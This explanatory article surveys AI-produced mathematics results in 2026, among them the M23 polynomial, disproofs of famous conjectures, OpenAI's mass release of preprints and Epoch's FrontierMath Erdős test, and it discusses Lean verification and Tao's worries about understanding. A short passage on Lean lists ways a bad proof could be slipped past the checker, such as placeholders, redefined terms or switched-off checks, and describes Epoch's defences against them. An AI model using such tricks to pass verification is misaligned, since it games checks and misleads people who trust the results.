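To get rational coefficients, mathematicians in the 1980s counted the families that match a given choice. If there is exactly one, the symmetries of the number system cannot exchange it for another, and in suitable cases this forces its coefficients to be rational. Versions of this method worked for every sporadic group except M23. For M23 with three special values of t, the count is never one.

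Huang and colleagues took the choice with the smallest count, which was seven. One of its loops swaps eight pairs of roots and leaves seven roots alone, and the other two loops each move all 23 roots around in a single cycle. One would expect the symmetries to mix all seven families together, in which case none of them could be rational. They computed the families anyway:

1. They ran an existing algorithm that calculates the curve behind each family in decimals.
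2. They used a second algorithm to recognise the decimals as exact numbers, much as a person might recognise 1.41421356 as the square root of 2.
3. For one of the seven, the exact numbers turned out to be far simpler than expected. The symmetries leave this family where it is.
4. They used exact algebra to turn the curve into a polynomial of degree 23 with rational coefficients that depend on t.
5. They replaced t with fractions, which gives ordinary polynomials, and simplified the results.

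The printed polynomial has coefficients of up to 14 digits, well within Epoch's limit of 99. The researchers didn't control the rounding errors in the early steps, so those steps prove nothing by themselves. That doesn't matter, because they then verified the finished polynomials without AI, using two standard algebra programs, Magma and PARI/GP.

The third step is the discovery. The authors call it miraculous and write, "We do not have a conceptual explanation for this."

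### What the people and the AI did

The project began at a workshop on AI and number theory on 27–30 May 2026, and the paper is dated 8 August. The authors used Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to search the literature, write code, test hypotheses, rule out other approaches, devise computational strategies, check results and proofread. AI wrote none of the paper's text. The authors disclose that Anthropic gave each of them a three-month subscription to Claude.

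This list includes more than routine work. The main difficulty in this project was choosing which calculation to attempt and getting it to run, and in such projects ruling out approaches and devising computational strategies are a large part of the research. But the paper doesn't specify which model suggested what, or whether a person or a model first proposed trying the case with seven families. The remarks Epoch quoted from two authors in August don't settle this either. The paper also doesn't give the number of rounds of work, and all that is known is that the exchanges were spread over about ten weeks.

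M23 seems to fit Epoch AI's reason for its human + AI label, which is that people would probably not have solved the problem without AI. The problem had been open for decades, and the team solved it within ten weeks of starting. The team also thanks two colleagues for discussions while "learning the theory", so at least some members were new to the method, and AI may have helped them learn it.

However, the case is not conclusive. The algorithm for the first step dates from 2014 and the software from 2019, so a determined specialist could perhaps have run the same calculation without AI. Six people working full time for ten weeks would also do more than a year of one person's work, which is longer than the 3–12 months that Epoch's contributor had guessed an expert would need.

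Epoch's treatment of another problem shows how much these labels depend on judgement. An elliptic curve is defined by a certain kind of cubic equation, and its rank is the number of independent rational points of infinite order on it. The record rank had been 29 since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*, a curve of rank at least 30 appeared on a public leaderboard on 20 August, and one of rank at least 31 followed three days later. Credit went to an internal Anthropic model, with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell.

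Epoch first marked this problem as solved by AI but now labels it human + AI, so it is very likely one of Benaich's five collaborations. The new label reduced AI's credit for this problem, whereas it would have increased AI's credit for M23. M23 is the better case to study because the page for this problem doesn't describe who did what.

### Where the decisive ideas came from

The model produced the decisive step in the hypergraph problem in a single conversation. In the M23 project, the decisive step came from a calculation, and the paper doesn't make clear whether a person or a model chose that calculation.

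Neither solution needed a new theory. GPT-5.4 Pro improved a recursive construction using an approach Brian had already considered, and the M23 team combined a strategy from the 1980s with software from the 2010s. In both cases, a promising calculation had looked too difficult or too unlikely to succeed, and AI made it easier to try. The hypergraph solution is the more creative use of AI, because the model had to invent an arrangement and prove that it works for every n, but the M23 polynomial is the more important result.

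The work left for mathematicians also differed. Brian had to read and judge a finished proof. He then planned to write it up for a journal, possibly with further results prompted by the AI's ideas, and offered Barreto and Price co-authorship. He also wanted to understand why the two bounds match so well. The M23 researchers, by contrast, worked alongside the models throughout and wrote the paper themselves. They still have to explain why one of the seven families is rational.

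More work remained on the 2-adic problem than on either of the others, because the two answers that Epoch's verifier accepted in June still lacked a proof. Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of Q2* recounts that Claude Fable 5 was unavailable by then, so David Roe and David Turturean tested whether GPT-5.5 Pro could fully prove its own solution.

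## Which mathematical results does the count of nine leave out?

The count of nine leaves out nearly all the best-known mathematics that AI had produced by October 2026, because it covers only Epoch's list of about 50 problems and most of the big results were on other problems. Between May and September, AI models disproved two famous conjectures, solved or advanced ten other long-standing problems, and answered one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Two days before the report came out, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems in one evening.

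| Date (2026) | Result | AI system | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | Internal OpenAI model | Mathematicians read the proof |
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions | Claude Fable | Direct calculation |
| 1 August | Ten results in mathematics and computer science | Internal version of OpenAI's Astra | Lean |
| 8 September | Breakdown of a fluid flow under the Navier-Stokes equations | About 10,000 agents running an unreleased OpenAI model | Lean |
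| 6 October | Results on 372 problems | Unreleased OpenAI model | Lean for 42% of them |

The table is not complete. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have reported advances in mathematics too.

### Two false conjectures

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a 3-by-3 grid with unit spacing have 12 such pairs, and better-chosen grids give somewhat more pairs when n is large. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than those grids. He expected that, for any exponent above 1, the number of pairs stays below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) singles out this problem, among the thousands he posed, as both simple to explain and mathematically deep.

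OpenAI announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows like n<sup>1+ε</sup>, where ε is a fixed positive number. It built them from number fields, which are number systems that extend the fractions. The whole numbers of such a system form a regular lattice in many dimensions, and the proof places part of that lattice in the plane.

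According to *A Discovery by Accident?*, the argument draws on three bodies of work that nobody had combined in this way. In *unit distance remarks*, published by OpenAI, outside mathematicians trace several of the ingredients to earlier research on codes and number fields. The model's main contribution therefore seems to have been connecting these tools to a problem about points in the plane.

It did so from a prompt that stated the problem precisely, demanded a complete solution and suggested no approach, according to EPRINC (2026), an energy policy research group. The run took about 32 hours of computing and cost roughly $1,000.

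The model had shown only that some ε exists. Mathematicians verified the proof, and one of them, Will Sawin, soon improved the result to an explicit exponent of about 1.014. The gain is tiny at ordinary sizes, since for a million points the extra factor (1,000,000<sup>0.014</sup>) is about 1.2. The best proven upper limit is still n<sup>4/3</sup>, so nobody knows the true growth rate.

Even so, the result quickly led to others. By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* listed five follow-up papers by people. In one of them, Thomas Bloom (who sits on Epoch's editorial board), Sawin and two colleagues disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. According to the conjecture, for any large finite set of numbers, either the sums or the products of pairs take nearly as many different values as possible.

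The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to move points. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and the polynomial map sending (x, y) to (x − y², y) reverses it. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches area or volume near each point. In this example it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture stated that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map reverses the original.

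Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, got Claude Fable to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. A counterexample must have a constant determinant and send two different points to the same place, so it can't be reversed. Anyone with algebra software can check both properties. In July, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. It disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case remains open.

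### Ten results for about $2,000

OpenAI's next announcement, which Willison (2026) covered on 1 August, contained ten results from an internal version of Astra, the model it released in September as GPT-6 Astra. Each one solves a long-standing problem or makes substantial progress on it. Three are fairly easy to state:

- Join every pair of points with a line in one of k colours, and try to avoid a triangle of a single colour. With two colours this is possible for five points but not for six. The model proved that the largest possible number of points grows faster than exponentially as k increases.
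- Take a convex shape (one without dents) whose centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. In the plane, its area is at most 4.5. The model found the maximum volume in every dimension.
- Two players who share quantum particles but cannot communicate answer a referee's questions. If they cannot be certain of winning one round, their chance of winning many simultaneous rounds should shrink as the number of rounds grows. The model proved that it shrinks exponentially.

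The computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of the result on quantum games in 2016 and always meant to return to it. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Yuen said GPT-5.5 had made little progress on the problem a month earlier. The new proof starts where Yuen's paper stopped and overcomes the limits of that paper's strategy, using techniques that Yuen thought specialists in neighbouring fields probably knew.

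People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated the arguments into Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the main files contain no unproved steps and assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A reader needs to read only twelve formal statements to confirm that they match the original questions.

OpenAI put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, at its prices for the model Sol. Willison understood the figure as the cost of each solution, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent money on without solving. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems and failed.

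Alpöge then gave the same ten problems to Fable, which was already publicly available, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Fable solved five within a day, which suggests that existing models could have found some of the results earlier if someone had given them the problems.

### Navier-Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians have wondered for decades whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time, for example because the speed becomes infinite at some point. OpenAI's agents constructed a flow that breaks down under a smooth external force. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, explains that the official statement of the prize problem allows such a force, but that the better-known question, which is still open, concerns a fluid with no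 force acting on it.

The project began on 1 September, when OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. It set its newest internal model to work on those that remained. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on a problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction, and got a promising result. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier-Stokes. Its coding tool, Codex, collected useful findings from each group of agents, and OpenAI included them in later prompts to the other groups.

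Eventually about 10,000 agents were running at once. They reached a solution 88 hours after the experiment began and took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean. They produced about 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million per agent. Linford (2026) reported the result on 9 September in *AI agents solve Navier-Stokes with a checkable proof*. Puri (2026) adds in *OpenAI Unleashed 10,000 AI Agents on a 90-Year-Old Maths Problem* that OpenAI will not claim the $1 million prize.

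The rumour turned out to concern Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had shown that a flow can break down under the Euler equations with a smooth force, and had checked the proof in Lean. They had also used the AI tools Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to Buckmaster, drafts of their work had gone into Codex, so he asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them.

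Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that the model did not "look up" user data, and didn't immediately answer the question about training. The company later said that his prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, and that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the unpublished work. Buckmaster never accused OpenAI of copying and said he did not know what the model had done. There is no evidence that it copied anything, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own statements about this.

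The two sides also disagreed about how to publish. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI offered either to let the two mathematicians publish their Euler result first or to have Buckmaster write a paper presenting OpenAI's result.

Even on OpenAI's account, the mathematicians deserve some of the credit for its timing, because the rumour about their work prompted the company to try the prize problems. OpenAI concentrated on Navier-Stokes because of its own result on the Euler equations. In a passage that Willison quoted on 9 September, Tao warned that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour is enough to make a company "flatten" a problem with AI.

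### The release of 6 October

A month later OpenAI published 722 preprints (papers that no journal has yet reviewed) on 372 problems in fields from number theory to computer science. It had tried about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the collection and gave the percentages from which most of these figures follow:

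| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | about 4,000 | |
| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9% of those tried |
| Complete solutions | about 234 | 63% of the 372 |
| Solutions of special cases | about 100 | 27% of the 372 |
| Other progress | about 37 | 10% of the 372 |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% of the 372 |
| Counterexamples | 78 | 21% of the 372 |
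| Proofs withdrawn by 10 October | 3 | |
| Proofs repaired by 10 October | 14 | |

The method was much simpler than for Navier-Stokes. OpenAI told Scientific American that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all the results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Scientific American also reported that the Navier-Stokes project cost millions of dollars. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000 per result, so all 372 would have cost about $37,000 to $372,000, plus whatever OpenAI spent on the roughly 3,600 problems that the model failed to advance.

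The most striking result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had wanted to prove since 1859. The hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which it equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians knew that the relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the hypothesis states that they all lie on its centre line. Nobody had ruled out zeros in even a thin band of fixed width along the strip's edges. OpenAI's model ruled them out in the outer eighth of the strip on each side.

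This limits the error in the usual estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly x<sup>7/8</sup>. When x is 10<sup>16</sup>, the error is at most about 10<sup>14</sup>, compared with about 10<sup>8</sup> if the full hypothesis holds. The paper is 199 pages long and has a complete Lean proof. The formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard Lean library's definition of the zeta function, so a mistake in translating the result into Lean is unlikely. OpenAI said that this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing.

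The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who had done this would have won "an instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists many of the other titles. One paper shows that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians already knew that four are too few and seven are enough, so the answer must be six or seven. Another paper slightly improves the Fourier transform, one of the most widely used algorithms in computing. The usual method takes about n log n steps, and the new one reduces the power of the logarithm from 1 to 0.9999999999999. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, doesn't expect anyone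 to use the new method soon and knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he thinks the ideas behind them will lead to some.

The collection is less reliable than the earlier announcements, each of which had a Lean proof or close attention from experts. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues", and it withdrew three papers a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and that the other two relied on the faulty construction.

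Many of the papers depend on one another. For instance, the release includes a 62-page paper on whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. That paper relies on two other new results from the release, so an error in either could invalidate it too.

Seventeen proofs were withdrawn or repaired in the first four days, which is few for such a large collection. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics. But hardly anyone could have read much of the collection in four days, so the true number of errors is probably higher. The Lean proofs are safe from errors of this kind, although as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that all the formal statements matched the original problems.

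The papers are also hard to read. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) used *oai-math-revised* later in October to invite students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite the papers and add missing citations. OpenAI released its prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the results, and followed some of its advice. But it rejected the group's request that AI companies "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models", which outside researchers cannot examine. OpenAI said it needs such tests to develop better tools for science.

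### One list and the whole field

Benaich mentions none of these results in the launch essay. PyTorchKR's key points from the deck also omit them, and mention mathematics only in connection with benchmarks. This is weak evidence that the deck leaves them out, because a few key points can't cover 244 slides, and some of the results may well appear there.

Timing could explain why the essay omits the October release, which came out less than two days before it, although Benaich writes that he was revising the report "right up to the last minute". Timing can't explain the other omissions, because the unit distance result had been public for more than four months and the Navier-Stokes result for one.

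Benaich is therefore right that AI is solving problems that defeated professional researchers, and he had much stronger evidence for this than the nine results he used. A reader who knew only that number would probably guess that AI solves an open problem every month or so, but OpenAI's model had just produced about 234 complete solutions, 26 times as many as Benaich counted.

The count is small mainly because Epoch's list has only 50 problems. AI autonomously solved four of them, or 8%, while OpenAI's model completely solved about 6% of the problems it tried. The rates may be similar by coincidence, since the problems and models differ, but they give no reason to think that Epoch's problems were unusually hard for AI.

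Epoch also excludes much of mathematics because it relies on verifiers. A verifier could easily have tested the Jacobian counterexample, but not a proof that part of an infinite strip contains no zeros.

Epoch's list is short, but Epoch fixed it in advance and has no AI model of its own to promote, whereas OpenAI chose which 4,000 problems to try and announced the results itself. The count of nine is a reasonable measure of progress on Epoch's list, but it is not a count of all the open problems that AI has solved.

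### The two months after the report

The count almost immediately became outdated as a guide to the field. On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with Claude over about six weeks. He must have started around when OpenAI published its partial result. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that the proof consisted of some 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. The organisations behind Lean and its main library certified both the statement and the proof the next day. Luke Sernau and collaborators soon produced a version of roughly 76,000 lines, which also passed independent checks.

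Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI separately published Lean proofs of a 1979 conjecture by Leslie Valiant. The conjecture, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem, concerns polynomials that are easy to define but hard to compute.

On 24 November OpenAI settled how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices must grow as n increases. Strassen's method, applied repeatedly, takes about n<sup>2.81</sup> steps, and decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. The October release already included a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. The November paper proves that no method can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

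In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the model constructed spaces that can be stretched and bent to match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, but not smoothly. The main result has a Lean proof.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), published two days earlier, comes closer to measuring the whole field. It ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. The ranking measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, not how hard it is, and the six months include about eight weeks after the report came out. Even so, 32% is a larger share than the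 18% of Epoch's list that Benaich's nine represent.

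## How much do these solutions show about AI's ability in mathematics?

The solutions show that AI can answer questions that professional mathematicians could not. They are weaker evidence of how often it succeeds, because people and companies mostly choose which results to announce. The best evidence of its success rate comes from FrontierMath Erdős, a controlled test that Epoch released on 1 September 2026. The best of five models solved two of the 68 problems. By the end of October, 17 of the problems had been solved.

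### Five objections to announced successes

In July 2026 Terence Tao lectured to the International Congress of Mathematicians on how their field should respond to AI. In the essay based on that lecture, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he objects that most of the evidence about AI's abilities has "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". In their paper on FrontierMath Erdős, Tom Adamczewski of Epoch and Thomas Bloom sort the faults he lists into four objections and add a fifth.

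People announce their successes but not their failures, so success rates are hard to work out. In early 2026, The Decoder reported on a database of attempts to solve Erdős problems with AI. Only 1–2% had succeeded, mostly on easier problems. A Google DeepMind team did publish its total in May, when it reported that its agent had resolved nine of 353 problems, or 2.5%. OpenAI also gave a total of about 4,000 problems for its October release. But in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton complained that the company had not explained how it selected them.

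The second objection is that announcements often leave out the number of attempts and the amount of computing used, or give the price of only the successful attempts.

Readers also often can't tell how much people helped. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who later prompted the hypergraph solution, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was open. According to Quanta Magazine, they learned to make the model believe that the problem was easier than it was. Price also gave each answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until he had something that looked right. These techniques don't supply any mathematics, but a more expert user could steer a model towards the key idea, and readers can't tell whether this happened without seeing the prompts. OpenAI's method in October, mostly a single prompt per result, gave people less opportunity to steer the model,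 but the company kept nearly all of the prompts private.

An AI's solution may also already exist in the literature. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced what he and Price believed was the first Erdős problem that an AI had solved by itself. A few hours later, another user of Bloom's website pointed out that Erdős had solved it in a 1977 paper. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind used Gemini to go through 700 conjectures that the site listed as open. It solved four problems and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

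Finding a lost solution is useful, but it takes a different skill from solving the problem. Many cases fall between the two. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick from his own papers in two of OpenAI's October solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart". He still called the solutions "deeply creative". Mathematicians build on earlier work in the same way, so this borrowing shouldn't count against AI.

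Adamczewski and Bloom added a fifth objection, that nobody systematically compares models on the same problems. A new result may therefore reflect a new ability, or only that nobody had asked a model to solve that problem before, as seems to be the case with some of OpenAI's August results.

Epoch's older collection, the source of Benaich's nine solutions, deals fairly well with two of the five objections. FrontierMath Erdős deals with nearly all of them:

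| Objection | Epoch's count of nine solutions | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| Failures go unreported | Mostly met: the list is fixed, but outsiders don't have to report failed attempts | Met: Epoch reports every problem |
| Costs are hidden | Not met: outsiders spend what they like | Met: $300 per attempt |
| Human guidance is unclear | Partly met: Epoch labels each solution, but relies on what the people involved tell it | Met: nobody guides the model |
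| The answer may be in the literature | Mostly met: experts believed the problems were open | Mostly met, for the same reason |
| Models don't face the same test | Not met: the count mixes different models and users | Met: same problems and budget |

### A test with 68 problems

Bloom's website listed 1,217 Erdős problems in August 2026, and 652 of them were open. Some are central to whole areas of mathematics. Others were obscure until the website made them popular, and AI had solved many of these with small changes to well-known techniques, so Bloom had criticised people for treating the site as a measure of AI progress. For the new test, he picked the 68 open problems he found most interesting and difficult. Each had to be hard and important enough that a person who solved it could publish the solution in a high-level journal.

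Bloom admits that his choice of problems is subjective, and it leans towards his own interests. Seven of the 68 are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Three are about the minimum number of colours needed to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. Each proposes a different number: five, six or seven. At most one of the three can be true, but a model can also score by disproving a statement. This is an advantage over the older collection, which probably contains some unsolvable problems.

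Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can use algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It must write its proof or disproof in Lean.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or about 3%. The other four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1) solved none.

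The two solutions cost $218 and $247. To get them, Epoch had to allow $300 for each of the 68 problems, about $20,000 in all, so the total came closer to $10,000 per solution. Tao's objection about costs matters because an announcement that mentioned only the successful attempts would have made the solutions look about 40 times cheaper.

Epoch also made extra attempts with the same model, with larger budgets and different settings. These don't count towards the score, but they raised the number of solved problems to five:

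| Problem | Question | Answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If every selection from n whole numbers has a different sum, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2<sup>n</sup>? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network be as close as one likes to needing only two colours, and still need infinitely many? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
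| 126 | If one adds every pair from n whole numbers, does the number of different primes dividing the sums grow faster than log n? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does every network with enough links contain every tree (a connected network without loops) of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | For every fraction α from 1 up to 2, is there a two-colourable pattern such that the largest network avoiding it has about n<sup>α</sup> links? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

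Each model had only one attempt per problem, so a score of two against zero could easily be luck. But GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time in the repeated attempts, so its lead over the other models is probably real.

Problem 1 is probably the oldest open problem that Erdős posed. He thought of it in 1931, when he was 18. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) are an obvious set in which every selection has a different sum. All 16 selections from 3, 5, 6 and 7 also have different sums, and the largest number is 7, compared with 8 for the first four powers of two. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>n</sup>. The best earlier construction had reduced the fraction to about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes when n is large enough.

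The model first solved this problem during the official run, but the solution didn't count. Epoch had underestimated the model's price and accidentally given the model nearly twice the intended budget, so Epoch later excluded any solution that cost more than $300. With a limit of $405, the score would have been three out of 68.

Larger budgets helped less than one might hope. The five solutions cost over $220,000 across all attempts, or about $44,000 each. Epoch's 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems all failed.

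### Famous proofs and a score of 3%

In the months around this test, AI disproved the unit distance conjecture and produced the 372 results of October. AI can score only 3% on a test and still have successes like these, because even a low success rate produces many solutions if a company tries enough problems. If OpenAI's model had GPT-6 Astra's success rate on Bloom's list, 4,000 attempts would still have yielded about 120 solutions.

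The problems on Bloom's list were also harder than most. They had to be open in August 2026, after AI users had spent months going through the Erdős problems, so the list left out problems of similar quality that AI had already solved. Bloom estimates that there were three to five of these, including the unit distance problem. If they had been included, AI would have started with about 4–7% of the list solved.

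Models do far better on difficult questions with known answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest questions in Epoch's original set. In First Proof, another controlled test, mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved in their own research but never posted online. Thirty referees judged the answers of four AI systems that used models available in May. For seven of the ten problems, the referees accepted at least one answer as it was or with minor revisions. These problems had short proofs, whereas nobody knew whether the 68 had proofs of any reasonable length.

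The budget explains some of the gap, especially for the Navier-Stokes result, which cost millions of dollars. It doesn't explain the October release, because those results probably cost roughly $100 to $1,000 each, not far from Epoch's limit. The model probably mattered more, because OpenAI used one that it had not released and that Epoch could not test.

The requirement to use Lean also made the test harder. A written proof can cite a theorem from an old paper, but a Lean proof can only use results that someone has already translated into Lean. OpenAI's written proof about unit distances was 18 pages long, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove one deep result from scratch. A model in Epoch AI's test could find a correct argument, run out of money while translating it, and score nothing. Epoch therefore warns that the scores may substantially underestimate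 mathematical ability.

That obstacle has since become smaller. Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes*, reports on a November test in which models had to translate research-level mathematics into Lean. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 49 of the 56 tasks, and GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2 each completed 48. Translating a known theorem is easier than discovering a new one, but models that translate this well would have more of their budget left for discovery.

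The original scores are therefore already a poor guide to what AI can do. As of 29 October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, or 25%, and OpenAI's October release had solved many of them. This figure combines everyone's efforts, with or without AI and at any cost, so it isn't a score for any one model. Still, all 68 problems had been open in August, and Bloom had chosen them because they looked so hard. In September Epoch concluded that AI breakthroughs on problems like these were "real but still fairly uncommon", a description that was out of date eight weeks later.

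### What a Lean proof guarantees

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. Epoch AI still has to rule out tricks that would get a bad proof accepted, such as leaving a gap behind a placeholder, redefining a term so that the statement becomes trivial, or switching off part of the check. It uses Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator compares the model's statement with Epoch's own copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through Lean's core program again. Epoch says that Lean itself surely contains bugs, but expects them to let a false proof through extremely rarely.

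The translation of the question into Lean is the weaker point, because Lean's conventions sometimes differ from those of ordinary mathematics. For instance, subtracting 3 from 2 as natural numbers gives 0 in Lean, because natural numbers can't be negative. An ordinary-looking formula can therefore mean something its author didn't intend, and Lean will then accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

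Of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős, 50 came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. When Epoch released the test, it said that its staff were not Lean experts, that there might be errors, and that it was looking for more reviewers.

In Google DeepMind's result from May, the agent proved or disproved nine formal statements, and Lean checked every one. The statements came from seven Erdős problems, and Epoch AI counts only four of those as unambiguously solved. In two others, the agent settled only some of the parts or a variant of the question. The answer to the seventh depends on the definition of "density", which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that a set contains. Mathematicians define it in several ways. The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and it is still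 open under a third.

These errors came from interpreting Erdős's questions, which he sometimes stated loosely, and not from Lean or the proofs. The risk of misinterpretation is much smaller for a well-known conjecture with standard definitions, such as the Riemann hypothesis.

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) argues that trust in mathematics is moving from the referee to Lean. This is probably an improvement for correctness, because Lean checks every step, while a referee may get tired or skip one that looks obvious. But a referee also judges whether a result is new, whether it matters and whether the paper explains it, and Lean can't help with those judgments.

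### The dispute over understanding

Tao's essay is mainly about this last point. If mathematicians only wanted as many solutions as possible, they would get many wrong ones, so they also want the solutions verified. But a computer can verify a proof that nobody understands, so Tao adds that authors should explain a proof clearly, other mathematicians should absorb it, and the result should eventually enter the textbooks. AI speeds up finding and checking proofs far more than it speeds up the later steps, and he expects "proof indigestion" as a result.

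He proposes that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it, and that a proof no human can explain is incomplete even if Lean has accepted it. By this standard, November's 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is incomplete until someone can explain it.

Tao finds that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and rush past the new idea. He also worries that they could become too smooth. When human authors struggle with a step, they tend to leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. As a young man, Tao wrote frustrated notes on Jean Bourgain's difficult papers, and by struggling through them he learned how Bourgain thought.

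Until recently, hardly anyone could solve a mathematical problem without understanding it, so a solution was good evidence of understanding. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Jess Werk's conclusion that "that proxy is now a problem". According to Bloom, people with little mathematical training now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI wrote and checked, and that no human will ever read.

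The opposite view is that a correct answer is valuable however anyone finds it. djbinder points out that mathematics is cumulative, and that "once a theorem is proven it stays proven". There are good practical reasons to agree. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and some of these need only a weaker version of it. A verified proof of what a theorem assumes makes that theorem unconditional, even if nobody can follow the proof. A disproof is also immediately useful because it can save people from spending years trying to prove something false.

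Aaronson defends the October results but accepts part of Tao's argument. He expects the ideas in those results to bring benefits, but only if somebody understands them. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, "unless, of course, you're happy to outsource" the understanding to AI as well.

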